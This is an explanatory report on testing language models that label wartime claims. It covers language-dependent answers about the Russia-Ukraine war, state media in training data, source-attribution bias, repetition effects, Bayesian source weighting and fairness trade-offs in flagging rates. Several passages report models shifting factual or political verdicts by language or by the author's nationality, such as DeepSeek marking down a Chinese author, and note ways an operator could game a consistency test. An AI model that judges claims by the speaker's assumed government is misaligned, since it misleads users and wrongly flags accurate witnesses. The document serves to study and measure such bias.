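The Russian wording resembles the way Russian state media portray Ukrainian activists. But the first version of the paper is based on one conversation in each language, and a second conversation in Russian might have been milder. Smirnov acknowledges this and recommends repeated trials. ChatGPT also translated the statement before analysing its politics, so each conversation already contained a different text when the analysis began. The experiment is an example of what a language effect could look like, but it does not establish how often one occurs.

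Smirnov also raises the possibility that ChatGPT was adapting properly to how each audience discusses politics. That could justify using different vocabulary, but not giving different answers about whether a missile hit a school.

### State media in the training text

Smirnov thinks the training text is the most plausible cause. Much of the Russian text about Ukrainian activists comes from state media and their allies, whereas much of the Ukrainian text comes from reform-minded outlets and the activists themselves. A model that learned from both could repeat whichever account was common in the language of the question. Chupilkin suggests more broadly that each side's messages also spread into third languages, but did not trace any of them through training data.

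The best evidence for this mechanism comes from China. Hannah Waight and colleagues published *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* in Nature in May 2026. They also described the work for general readers in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published by Good Authority. They first searched a typical training set drawn from the web and found that text coordinated by the Chinese state was 41 times as common as text from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Commercial models could also reproduce distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that their developers had not filtered out all of this text.

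The researchers then trained an open model further on state-coordinated documents. The model had answered in Chinese that China was an autocracy, but after this training it answered that China was a democracy. Any extra Chinese text might have shifted the model's answers somewhat, but Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) reports that state-scripted news produced more pro-government answers than other Chinese text did. The effect was also stronger when the researchers asked in Chinese than in English, as the explanation predicts.

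This experiment shows that state media can make a model's answers differ between languages, but it cannot show how much of the difference in commercial models comes from state media. The researchers also caution that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones. They separately asked GPT-5.5 about politics in 38 countries, in English and in each country's own language. They included only countries that are home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. The less open a country's media, the more often the local-language answers portrayed its rulers more favorably than the English ones did.

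The share of state media in training data varies greatly between languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched a large public training collection for pages from state and public broadcasters, newspapers and news agencies. These outlets supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, but only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. The Chinese figure is compatible with Waight's because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while state-coordinated text also circulates through reposts and ordinary web pages, and because Wikipedia is itself a small part of the web. A high share is not always a sign of propaganda. The share in Norwegian Nynorsk is 7.7%, and all of it comes from editorially independent broadcasters.

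Li and colleagues also found that state media can affect answers without being in the training text. When models retrieved articles from a country's state media before answering questions about territorial disputes, their answers moved towards that country's claims. The shift was largest with articles in English, which governments write for foreigners. A labeller with web search could therefore give different verdicts in Russian and Ukrainian just because it found different pages. To separate the effect of retrieved pages from that of training, an evaluator can run the swap test once with search switched off and once with the same documents supplied in every language.

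### Other causes of a difference

Ordinary people's opinions could produce much the same pattern as state media. If most Swedes sympathise with Ukraine and write accordingly, a model trained on Swedish text may learn that sympathy without any government's involvement. The correlation Chupilkin found with public opinion fits this explanation at least as well as it fits information warfare. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* similarly notes that social norms and literary traditions also make Chinese text distinctive, though the state shapes some of these too. Companies may also use different people to rate a model's answers in different languages during training, as Smirnov suggests, and those raters may have different politics.

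A simpler explanation is that the translations differ in meaning. Software both produced and checked Chupilkin's translations, and the paper acknowledges that this does not establish that they are equivalent. If a language's word for "justified" is closer to "understandable", the pro-Russian statements become easier to accept in that language. The three models' agreement does not rule this out, because all three received the same translations. Questionnaires about ideology have a similar problem. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which compared five models in three languages, cautions against attributing its results to language alone, partly because the form of the questionnaire also matters.

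Models also learn small languages from little text, much of it of poor quality. A model that only half understands a statement may give it a middling score regardless of its content, which would pull the balance towards zero. Since the balance favours Ukraine in every language Chupilkin studied, a balance nearer zero looks like a lean towards Russia. Suppose a model understood 57% of the statements in Sango and scored them as it does in the average country's languages, but scored the rest without regard to their content. Its balance would be about −27, the same as Chupilkin found for Sango.

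This affects the map of countries. The Central African Republic had the score leaning most towards Russia, at −38.25, and Chupilkin calls the overlap with its military ties to Russia suggestive. But its official languages are French and Sango, and if its score is the average of the two, French must be at about −49, which is slightly more favourable to Ukraine than the average country. The republic's place on the map would then depend entirely on Sango, a language the models may barely understand.

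Poor comprehension is a much less likely explanation for the gap between Russian and Ukrainian, or for the result in Mandarin. Chupilkin's checks do not distinguish the languages that models know well from those they know badly. An evaluator could do so by adding control pairs with undisputed answers, such as "Mariupol is in Ukraine" and "Mariupol is in Portugal". If a model scores the two statements 95 points apart in English but only 50 apart in Sango, its other Sango scores are weak evidence of how it judges the war.

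### Labellers that are wrong in every language

A labeller that makes the same mistake in every language passes the swap test. One that rejected every claim helpful to Russia, including the true account of the missile in Przewodów, would get a perfect score if it did so in Russian, Ukrainian and English. An operator could also guarantee a pass by translating every question into English before giving it to the model. Users would then get consistent answers, but those answers would include any errors the model makes in English.

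When a labeller fails, the evaluator can still check whether the differences between languages tend to favour one side. Suppose its verdicts on 200 factual claims differ between Russian and Ukrainian in 30 cases, and the verdict in Russian is more favourable to Russia in 26 of them. If either direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. But the split wouldn't show whether the labeller is too lenient towards Russia in Russian, too harsh in Ukrainian, or both.

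Asking in more languages and taking the majority verdict would not settle this, because all the answers come from one model and may share its errors. The evaluator also needs to test the model in both languages on claims from each side whose answers are known. If the Russian verdicts are wrong on most of the settled claims where the two languages differ, they are probably also less reliable on open claims of a similar kind. Steinert and Kazenwadel could tell that the Arabic estimates were further off only because they had independent death tolls to compare them with.

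## The same claim attributed to different sources

A swap test can also keep the language fixed and change the speaker. The result is harder to interpret, because a claim is equally true in Russian and Ukrainian but may be more credible coming from one speaker than from another. Most experiments have measured only how much a model's answer changes when the name changes, not whether the speakers' records justify the change.

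### Officials, nationalities and country labels

*In Generative AI we Trust* (2023), an early experiment, tested ChatGPT and Bing Chat on 25 statements about Russia's war on Ukraine and other political topics, in three languages and under five source conditions. Naming the speaker mostly made no statistically significant difference, though wrong "conspiracy theory" labels became less common when the prompt named American officials as the speakers. A test with 25 statements could easily miss a moderate effect.

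Germani and Spitale ran a much larger experiment in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Science Advances, November 2025). They asked four models to write a total of 4,800 short statements on the right position to hold on 24 topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. The prompt named no author in one condition, and in the others it attributed the statement to a person, a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

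When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models. The drop was largest on the three geopolitical topics: Taiwan's sovereignty and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

| Model | Developer's country | Change in agreement on geopolitical topics, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | China | −24.4 |
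| Grok 2 | United States | −14.2 |
| Mistral | France | −4.5 (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | United States | −2.6 |

DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, therefore marked down Chinese authors the most. On the war in Ukraine, its agreement fell by 23.2 points for a Chinese author. On Gaza, it rose by 1.2 points for a Chinese author and fell by 1.5 for an American one.

The models' explanations suggest why attribution changed their scores. DeepSeek's agreement with a pro-Ukrainian statement it had written was 95% when the author was described as "a person" and 15% when the author was described as Chinese, on the grounds that the statement departed from China's official neutrality. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of public healthcare fell from 95% to zero when the author was described as American, on the grounds that the statement did not match the American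 system. Germani and Spitale think the models lower their scores when a statement departs from the views they associate with the author's government. If so, agreement might rise when a statement attributed to a Chinese author matches Beijing's position, but the experiment could hardly detect this because average agreement was already too high to rise much.

All the statements were also opinions, so the ratings don't show whether DeepSeek would disbelieve a Chinese witness to a missile strike.

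Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, used the viewpoints of states instead of individuals. For each of 109 historical events, such as the Korean War, they wrote one account from each of two countries' perspectives, choosing the countries from the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. A model could pick one account, call both equally correct or call both wrong. The researchers first presented the accounts without country names, then named the countries, then swapped the names.

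The study reports percentages, which convert to the following numbers of events for the English prompts. GigaChat's home country is counted as the Soviet Union. (One of the researchers works at Sber AI, part of the Sberbank group that makes GigaChat.)

| Model and home country | Events involving that country | Chose the home account: names hidden → shown | Chose the other account: names hidden → shown |
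|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, United States | 50 | 39 → 38 | 9 → 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, United States | 50 | 13 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Qwen2.5, China | 62 | 18 → 13 | 20 → 13 |
| GigaChat-Max, Soviet Union | 65 | 16 → 6 | 35 → 31 |

Naming the countries did not make any of the four models choose its home country's account more often. GPT-4o mini strongly preferred the American account even with the names hidden, so it was responding to the content rather than the label. When the countries were named, GigaChat's choices of the Soviet account fell from 16 to six, and it called both accounts equally correct 18 times instead of five. Even if GigaChat dropped all 16 of its original Soviet choices and made six new ones, a split as uneven as 16 to six would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. The smaller changes in the other models could easily be chance.

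Swapping the names often led models to reject both accounts. On the events involving the United States and China, Qwen called both wrong 67% of the time with swapped names and never with the correct ones. This may reflect a mismatch between account and source rather than source bias. For example, one of the American accounts credits the Truman Doctrine, a policy of resisting communism, with defending Greek democracy. A careful reader who saw that account attributed to Moscow would suspect a mistake. To avoid this problem, an evaluator needs claims that either side could plausibly have made, such as a claim that a bridge has collapsed.

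### Choosing among outlets

A labeller that searches the web must choose which reports to rely on. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how the outlet's name affects that choice in 12 models, most of them small. It used articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. For each event, the model acted as an editor and chose which article to publish.

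Most of the larger models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted noticeably, and right-leaning articles did better under a left-leaning or centrist name. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about outlets barely helped and sometimes strengthened the preference. Salnikov and colleagues likewise found that asking for an unbiased answer had little consistent effect. Operators therefore can't assume that such an instruction removes source bias.

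Asking a model which outlets it trusts is also a poor substitute for testing it. Khan and colleagues found that models' stated rankings often differed from those implied by their choices of article. The form of an outlet's name also affected the results. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given its full name, but in only 53% when given its handle on X. An evaluator should use whichever form the labeller will see in practice.

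Chatbots show similar preferences in the sources they cite. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found that, among the outlets the researchers had selected, ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN. Neither this study nor Khan's shows that the preferences are wrong, since the outlets may differ in accuracy.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or event. They attributed the facts to made-up sources, which removed the effect of a real outlet's reputation, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. In a war, that ranking would favour an official denial over a resident's account of an attack.

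Repetition could reverse the models' preference for a government's version over a social media user's. When the researchers showed one user's version twice, the models came to prefer it, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. When they named two different users above a single copy, the shift was only about 6 points. The models therefore responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who supported the claim.

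*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found the same weakness in Google's Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, using claims that contradicted known facts. Flash accepted 6% of these claims when they appeared alone, 31% after three identical reports from invented outlets, and 51% when the three reports used different wording. The figures for Pro were 6%, 16% and 31%. When told in a note that the reports came from one source, Pro accepted none of the false claims. A labeller may therefore do better if its operator traces reports to their origin before passing them on.

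Models also seem to judge real sources badly. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that in a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on popularity as on reliability. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source cues biased people's judgments of fallacies more than those of language models.

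### How much a source should change the verdict

A University of Zurich press release about Germani and Spitale's study advises users to treat it as a warning sign if a model's answers change when they name a source for the text. This is sensible advice for marking an essay, where the author's nationality should not affect the grade. It is too strict for labelling factual claims, because a speaker's record of accuracy is evidence about whether a claim is true.

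Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the justified change. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4. Then

- odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio
- likelihood ratio = chance that the outlet asserts the claim if it is true ÷ chance that the outlet asserts it if it is false

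If an outlet is twice as likely to assert a claim when it is true as when it is false, its report has a likelihood ratio of 2. The report should move a labeller from 50% (odds of 1) to 67% (odds of 2). If the labeller already gave the claim a 90% chance (odds of 9), the same report should move it only to 95% (odds of 18). Evaluators should therefore compare proportional changes in odds, because equally justified changes can differ in percentage points.

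The rule also lets us infer how the labeller treats an outlet from the change in its probability. If naming the outlet moves the labeller from 50% to 20%, the odds have fallen from 1 to ¼. The labeller is therefore treating the outlet as four times as likely to assert the claim if the claim is false as if it is true. A report from an outlet that asserts true and false claims equally often should leave the labeller at 50%, so a drop to 20% goes well beyond ignoring an unreliable outlet.

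Bayes' rule also shows why copies should not count as additional evidence. Three outlets that investigate separately, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply the odds by 8 and move the labeller from 50% to 89%. If all three republish one agency's report, the odds only double, which moves the labeller to 67%.

### Counting only the excess

To find the justified change, the evaluator needs a set of resolved claims, including claims the outlet did not make. The share of the outlet's reports that are true is not enough. If 80% of an outlet's reports are true, its likelihood ratio is 4 when half of all claims in circulation are true, but only 1 when 80% of them are, because the outlet then does no better than picking claims at random.

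Suppose the evaluator has 100 true claims and 100 false ones about air strikes, and counts how many true and how many false claims each of three outlets asserted. The evaluator then takes new claims that the ministry's labeller rates as 50% likely to be true when no source is named, and gives them to the labeller again, attributed to each outlet in turn.

| Named source | True claims asserted | False claims asserted | Likelihood ratio | Justified chance of being true | Labeller's answer | Excess |
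|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy news agency | 40 | 20 | 2 | 67% | 20% | −47 points |
| Enemy propaganda site | 10 | 40 | ¼ | 20% | 20% | None |
| The ministry's press office | 30 | 30 | 1 | 50% | 67% | +17 points |

Naming the enemy's news agency or propaganda site as the source lowers the labeller's answer by 30 points in either case, so a test that measured only the raw change would score the two the same. The fall is fully justified for the propaganda site. For the news agency, the answer should have risen, so the excess is more than 30 points. Naming the ministry's press office raises the answer by 17 points, which its record doesn't support.

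A labeller that sees no named source may guess at one, which could affect the 50% starting point. The evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing two named outlets. Whatever the starting point, the labeller's odds for the news agency divided by its odds for the press office should equal the ratio of their likelihood ratios, which is 2, but here the result is ⅛.

The outlet's record is an estimate. With 40 true claims and 20 false ones, the 95% range for the agency's likelihood ratio is about 1.3 to 3.2, so any answer from 56% to 76% is justified. With a tenth as many claims, any answer from 32% to 90% would be justified. The labeller's answer of 20% is outside both ranges, but an answer of 45% would count as biased only with the larger set.

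None of the source experiments compared the models' changes with the sources' records in this way. A stranger described only as "a person from China" has no such record, and nationality alone is weak evidence of whether a factual claim is true. The justified likelihood ratio would usually be close to 1, so if a change like DeepSeek's also appeared on factual claims, nearly all of it would be excess.

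### Records in wartime

A single likelihood ratio for each outlet is too crude for a war, because accuracy varies with the topic and with whom the claim helps. An army's spokesman may be reliable about where a strike landed but unreliable about how many civilians it killed. If a defence ministry announces a success 80% of the time whether or not it happened, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a labeller's estimate. Suppose the same ministry admits 10% of its real losses and announces an imaginary loss only 0.5% of the time. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and should move a labeller from 50% to 95%. This is why General Chauhan's confirmation that India had lost jets was strong evidence, even for someone who distrusted Indian officials' other statements.

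DeepSeek marked the pro-Ukrainian statement down because a Chinese author was unlikely to make it. That reasoning would fail badly for a factual claim, which can be more credible when it comes from an unlikely speaker, provided the speaker would be even less likely to make it if it were false.

Sources also tell the truth when it suits them, as Russia's defence ministry did in its statements about Przewodów and Snake Island. A labeller that applied the ministry's overall record to these statements might have rejected both. The evaluator should therefore calculate separate likelihood ratios for each kind of claim, and for claims that help the speaker's side and claims that hurt it. These divisions quickly reduce the number of resolved claims in each group, which widens the ranges. Peacetime records can fill some of the gaps, but a government may spend years building a reputation for accuracy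 and then rely on it to make one important lie believable.

The hardest problem is deciding which of an outlet's past claims were true. Suppose the ministry's own fact-checkers supply the reference labels and wrongly mark 20 of the enemy news agency's 40 true claims as false. The agency now appears to have asserted 20 of 80 true claims and 40 of 120 false ones. Its likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 0.75, and the justified answer falls from 67% to 43%. The labeller's excess shrinks from 47 points to 23, so the biased fact-checking makes a biased labeller look fairer even though the labeller has not changed.

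Using a language model to compile the records doesn't remove this dependence. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) had eight models mark whether Russian state media attributed economic news to Russian officials. Earlier research, based on human labels, had found that these outlets credited officials with good news more often than they blamed them for bad news. The labels from two models reversed that finding, even though deciding whom a news story credits is easier than deciding whether its account of a battle is true.

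Li and colleagues have collected 118 million state media articles from 136 countries, which could be used to build such records. They also tested software that splits articles into separate factual statements. An evaluator could use the archive to look up what an outlet asserted and when, but would still need independent evidence of which statements were true. As a precaution, the evaluator could calculate each record with several sets of reference labels, including those of fact-checkers from both sides, and count as source bias only the excess that remains under all of them.

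If the labels are too disputed even for that, the evaluator can still publish the likelihood ratio that the labeller's answers imply, which requires no record. Suppose a ministry's labeller lowers its probability that a strike happened from 50% to 20% when the report is attributed to the enemy's news agency. The ministry would then have to defend the assumption that the agency is four times as likely to report a false strike as a real one.

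Evaluators can also get around the missing records by using claims whose evidence has been independently verified. Once outside investigators have verified a video, it should hardly matter who released it. An evaluator could give the labeller the video of the Tomahawk at Minab and the investigators' findings, naming Iran's Mehr News Agency as the publisher in one version and Reuters in the other. Any substantial difference between the answers would be more than the change of publisher justifies.

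## Unequal flagging rates, from American parties to home countries

An evaluator without good records of each source's accuracy might instead compare the share of each side's claims that a labeller flags. Suppose a ministry's labeller flags 31% of the claims that help the ministry and 52% of those that help the enemy. The gap could come from bias, or from the enemy spreading more falsehoods. American researchers have studied the same ambiguity for years, because conservatives accuse social media companies of punishing them for their politics.

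### Republicans and Democrats on X

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, analysed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 presidential election. Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend the pro-Trump users as the pro-Biden ones, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* (2024). But the pro-Trump users had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites. Because professional raters of news sites might lean left, the researchers also used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people and from Republicans alone, and the difference in sharing remained both times. They found similar patterns in other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

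MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where some of the researchers work, said the gap in suspensions was therefore not evidence of biased policies. But a company that was harsher on Trump's supporters could have produced the same gap, so it isn't evidence of fair policies either. The study also judged each link by the site it came from, so an accurate story on a poor site counted against the person who shared it.

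In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) looked at individual posts on X and relied on the judgement of X's users. Through X's Community Notes programme, users propose corrections to posts, and X displays a correction only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. The researchers analysed 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred each poster's party, mainly from the accounts the poster followed.

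| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Notes rated helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 |
| Share of proposed notes rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |

Republican posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democratic posts, and other ways of inferring party gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394, so the gap did not arise because Republicans posted more. The Republican share also rose from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of helpful ones. If Democrats dominated the programme and targeted Republicans, the need for agreement across political lines should have lowered that share.

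In *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), the same three researchers, Renault, Mosleh and Rand, studied the fact-checks that X users requested from Grok and Perplexity. Both models were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. On posts that both had rated, the models agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one model called the post true and the other called it false. One of them had to be wrong each time, so their average error rate was at least 6.8%.

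More Republicans than Democrats asked Grok about posts, while more Democrats than Republicans asked Perplexity, but members of both parties asked more often about Republican posts. Both models flagged Republican posts at a higher rate, which is some evidence that those posts contained more falsehoods. The evidence is weaker because the two models learned from much of the same text, which could give them the same lean.

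It is hard to tell whether a model's mistakes fall more heavily on one party, because the professional fact-checkers whose ratings serve as the reference often disagree with one another. In a sample of 100 posts, they agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, with Perplexity's ratings 57.7% of the time and with Grok's 54.5% of the time. A later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and found 59.3% agreement among the fact-checkers and 57.9% agreement with Grok.

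### Who picks the claims and who judges them

Critics reply that the choice of posts can be biased too. A blog post on Science 2.0 argued that the Community Notes figures show only that Republicans "are caught twice as often", and complained that some of the corrected posts concerned trivia such as the release date of a video game. The objection has some merit, because the study compared how many posts each party wrote but not how many people saw them, and more people probably try to correct a widely seen post. The gap also varied by subject. Republicans wrote 82% of the health posts that received helpful notes but only 64% of the economic ones, so checking more economic claims would have produced a smaller gap.

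Relying on agreement across political lines also has a weakness, because the percentage of notes rated helpful doesn't show why the others failed. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 were rated helpful. His critics may have mostly attacked accurate posts, as the researchers' account implies, or Democrats may have refused to endorse some valid corrections of their own president.

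Wack and Warren found that among questioned posts that Grok judged accurate, fewer than 2% carried a displayed note calling them misleading. That is a rough false-alarm rate for Community Notes. Calculating it separately for each party would be more informative than counting flags, though it would still depend on Grok's verdicts being right.

### The arithmetic of equal treatment

A labeller can treat two sides identically and still flag 31% of the claims that favour the operator and 52% of those that favour its opponent. This happens if the labeller flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones on both sides, but 30% of the operator-favouring claims are false compared with 60% of the opponent-favouring ones.

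| Per 100 claims | Operator-favouring | Opponent-favouring |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 30 | 60 |
| False claims flagged (80%) | 24 | 48 |
| True claims flagged (10%) | 7 | 4 |
| All claims flagged | 31 | 52 |
| Share of flags that are right | 77% | 92% |
| Share of unflagged claims that are false | 9% | 25% |

When the error rates are equal on both sides, the difference in flagging follows directly from the difference in base rates:

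- gap in flagging rates = gap in base rates × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is 0.30 × 0.70, or 21 percentage points.

However, a base rate describes a set of claims, not a country. Suppose 30% of each side's claims are false. The ministry's staff give the labeller a random sample of the claims that help the ministry, but they pick out suspicious-looking claims that help the enemy, and 60% of those are false. The labeller will still flag 31% of the first set and 52% of the second. It treats the two sides equally, but anyone who read the flags as a measure of honesty would wrongly conclude that the enemy lies more often.

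Biased raters do more damage because they can hide a biased labeller. Suppose again that 30 of 100 enemy-favouring claims are false, but the raters also mark 30 of the 70 true ones as false, so the reference labels contain 60 false claims and 40 true ones. A labeller that has learned the raters' habits flags 24 of the 30 false claims, 24 of the 30 mislabelled true ones and 4 of the other 40. Measured against the raters' labels, it has caught 48 of 60 false claims (80%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 40 true ones (10%), the same rates as in the table. In reality, it has flagged 28 of 70 true claims, a false-alarm rate of 40%.

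So if the ministry argues that its labeller flags the enemy's claims more often because a larger share of them are false, it also has to show how it chose the claims and who decided which were false.

### Why an imperfect labeller cannot equalise everything

In the table of equal treatment, a flag on an enemy-favouring claim is more likely to be right than a flag on a ministry-favouring one. The same odds formula that applies to a source's record explains why. A flag is evidence that a claim is false, and its strength is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

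- odds that a flag is right = (false claims ÷ true claims) × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The second factor is 8 on both sides. Multiplying it by 30/70 gives odds of 24 to 7, and by 60/40 gives odds of 12 to 1. If the error rates are equal but the base rates differ, flags must be more reliable on one side than the other, unless the labeller never flags a true claim or never catches a false one.

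The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), during a dispute over software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the software had rated black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. The company behind the software replied that, in the same data, a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Black defendants in the data had a higher recorded rate of reoffending, and when groups' rates differ, an imperfect predictor with equally reliable ratings must have unequal error rates.

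Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Take a labeller that is calibrated on each side's claims and gives false claims an average 80% chance of being false. If 30 claims in 100 are false, calibration requires the stated chances to add up to 30. The false claims account for 24, which leaves 6 for the 70 true claims, an average of about 9% each. If 60 are false, the total must be 60 and the false claims account for 48, which leaves 12 for the 40 true claims, an average of 30% each. True claims that help the enemy are therefore rated more than three times as likely to be false, although the labeller is calibrated on both sides. Only equal base rates or perfect prediction would avoid this.

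The ministry's labeller in the two-sided table had the same base rates, yet its flags were about equally reliable on both sides. A ministry could advertise that similarity, but it resulted from the labeller's unequal errors.

### Equal error rates or equally reliable flags

An evaluator therefore has to decide which inequality matters more. For a wartime labeller, the most important comparison is probably between the two false-alarm rates. A doctor who accurately reports civilian deaths should face the same risk of a disinformation label whichever army killed them. False-alarm rates are also harder to manipulate with the choice of claims. If the ministry added 100 crude enemy fakes to the set and the labeller caught them all, the share of correct flags on enemy-favouring claims would rise from 92% to 97%, and the detection rate from 80% to over 92%. The false-alarm rate would stay at 10%,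 because it depends only on true claims. (The ministry could still lower it by adding true claims that nobody would doubt, so an evaluator should match the two sides' claims for difficulty.)

There is also a good case for reliable flags. A news editor who sees a flag doesn't know whether the claim is true, so the editor can't judge how far to trust the flag from the false-alarm rate alone. In the table of equal treatment, 23% of flags on ministry-favouring claims are wrong, compared with 8% of flags on enemy-favouring claims. If a platform deleted every flagged post, a deleted post that helped the ministry would be about three times as likely to have been accurate as one that helped the enemy.

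A labeller can also make fewer mistakes overall by using base rates. If it flags every claim that is more likely false than true, it will flag a ministry-favouring claim only when the evidence is at least 2.3 times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. For an enemy-favouring claim, the threshold is only 0.67, so the labeller may flag a claim even when the evidence slightly favours its being true. Someone who cares only about the number of errors should accept this, provided the base rates are correct.

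That condition is hard to meet in a war. The ministry may have estimated the enemy's base rate from its labeller's own past flags, in which case every false alarm makes the next one more likely. A side's average is also a poor substitute for a speaker's record. Doctors at the hospital in Minab and Iran's state broadcaster could both make claims that help Iran, but nobody should hold the broadcaster's falsehoods against the doctors. The evaluator can use error rates to judge whether the labeller is fair, and the operator can publish how reliable the flags are on each side so that readers know how to interpret them.

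Both need many resolved claims. The table's 10% false-alarm rate on enemy-favouring claims comes from four wrong flags among 40 true claims, which is compatible with an underlying rate from about 4% to 23%.

### Political bias tests at the laboratories

AI companies run their own political bias tests, partly under pressure from the American government. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. The companies' tests mostly examine how a model discusses politics, not whether it gets facts right.

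OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, one immigration question is about the border's role in security, and another begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. It penalised them for dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, or refusing without good reason.

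The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Charged liberal questions moved the models further from neutrality than charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed political bias, though this counts all replies, most of which have nothing to do with politics. The test leaves out web search, which a wartime labeller would often need, and its treatment of the user's views has little bearing on a labeller. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, noted a mismatch between the test and OpenAI's talk of objectivity.

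Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses a swap test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In one pair, for example, the first request is for a persuasive essay defending one party's healthcare policy, and the second is for an essay defending the other party's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the paired answers by comparing their depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 66%. When GPT-5 graded a subsample, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Anthropic focused on American politics and did not test international disputes.

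Newer Claude models score higher still. Anthropic reported 99% for its three 5.5 models in October 2026, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That machine-run website also tested two of the three models on 36 prompt pairs of its own, and a grader from outside Anthropic judged them even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%, so a test this small, especially one with a different design, could not confirm or refute the 99% figure.

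Other tests of the same companies' models produced quite different results. Schaul (2026) asked several models more than two dozen political questions for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The model behind ChatGPT gave almost exclusively left-leaning arguments, Gemini gave both sides in over 90% of its answers, and Grok used left-leaning arguments more often on average. Four months later, researchers told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American midterm races. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

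Grok looked slightly left-leaning when asked about policy and strongly Republican when forced to pick a candidate, but scored 96% for even-handedness when asked to write for both sides. The tests used different versions of Grok, but they also measured different behaviour. None of them measured how often Grok would wrongly flag a true claim that hurt Republicans.

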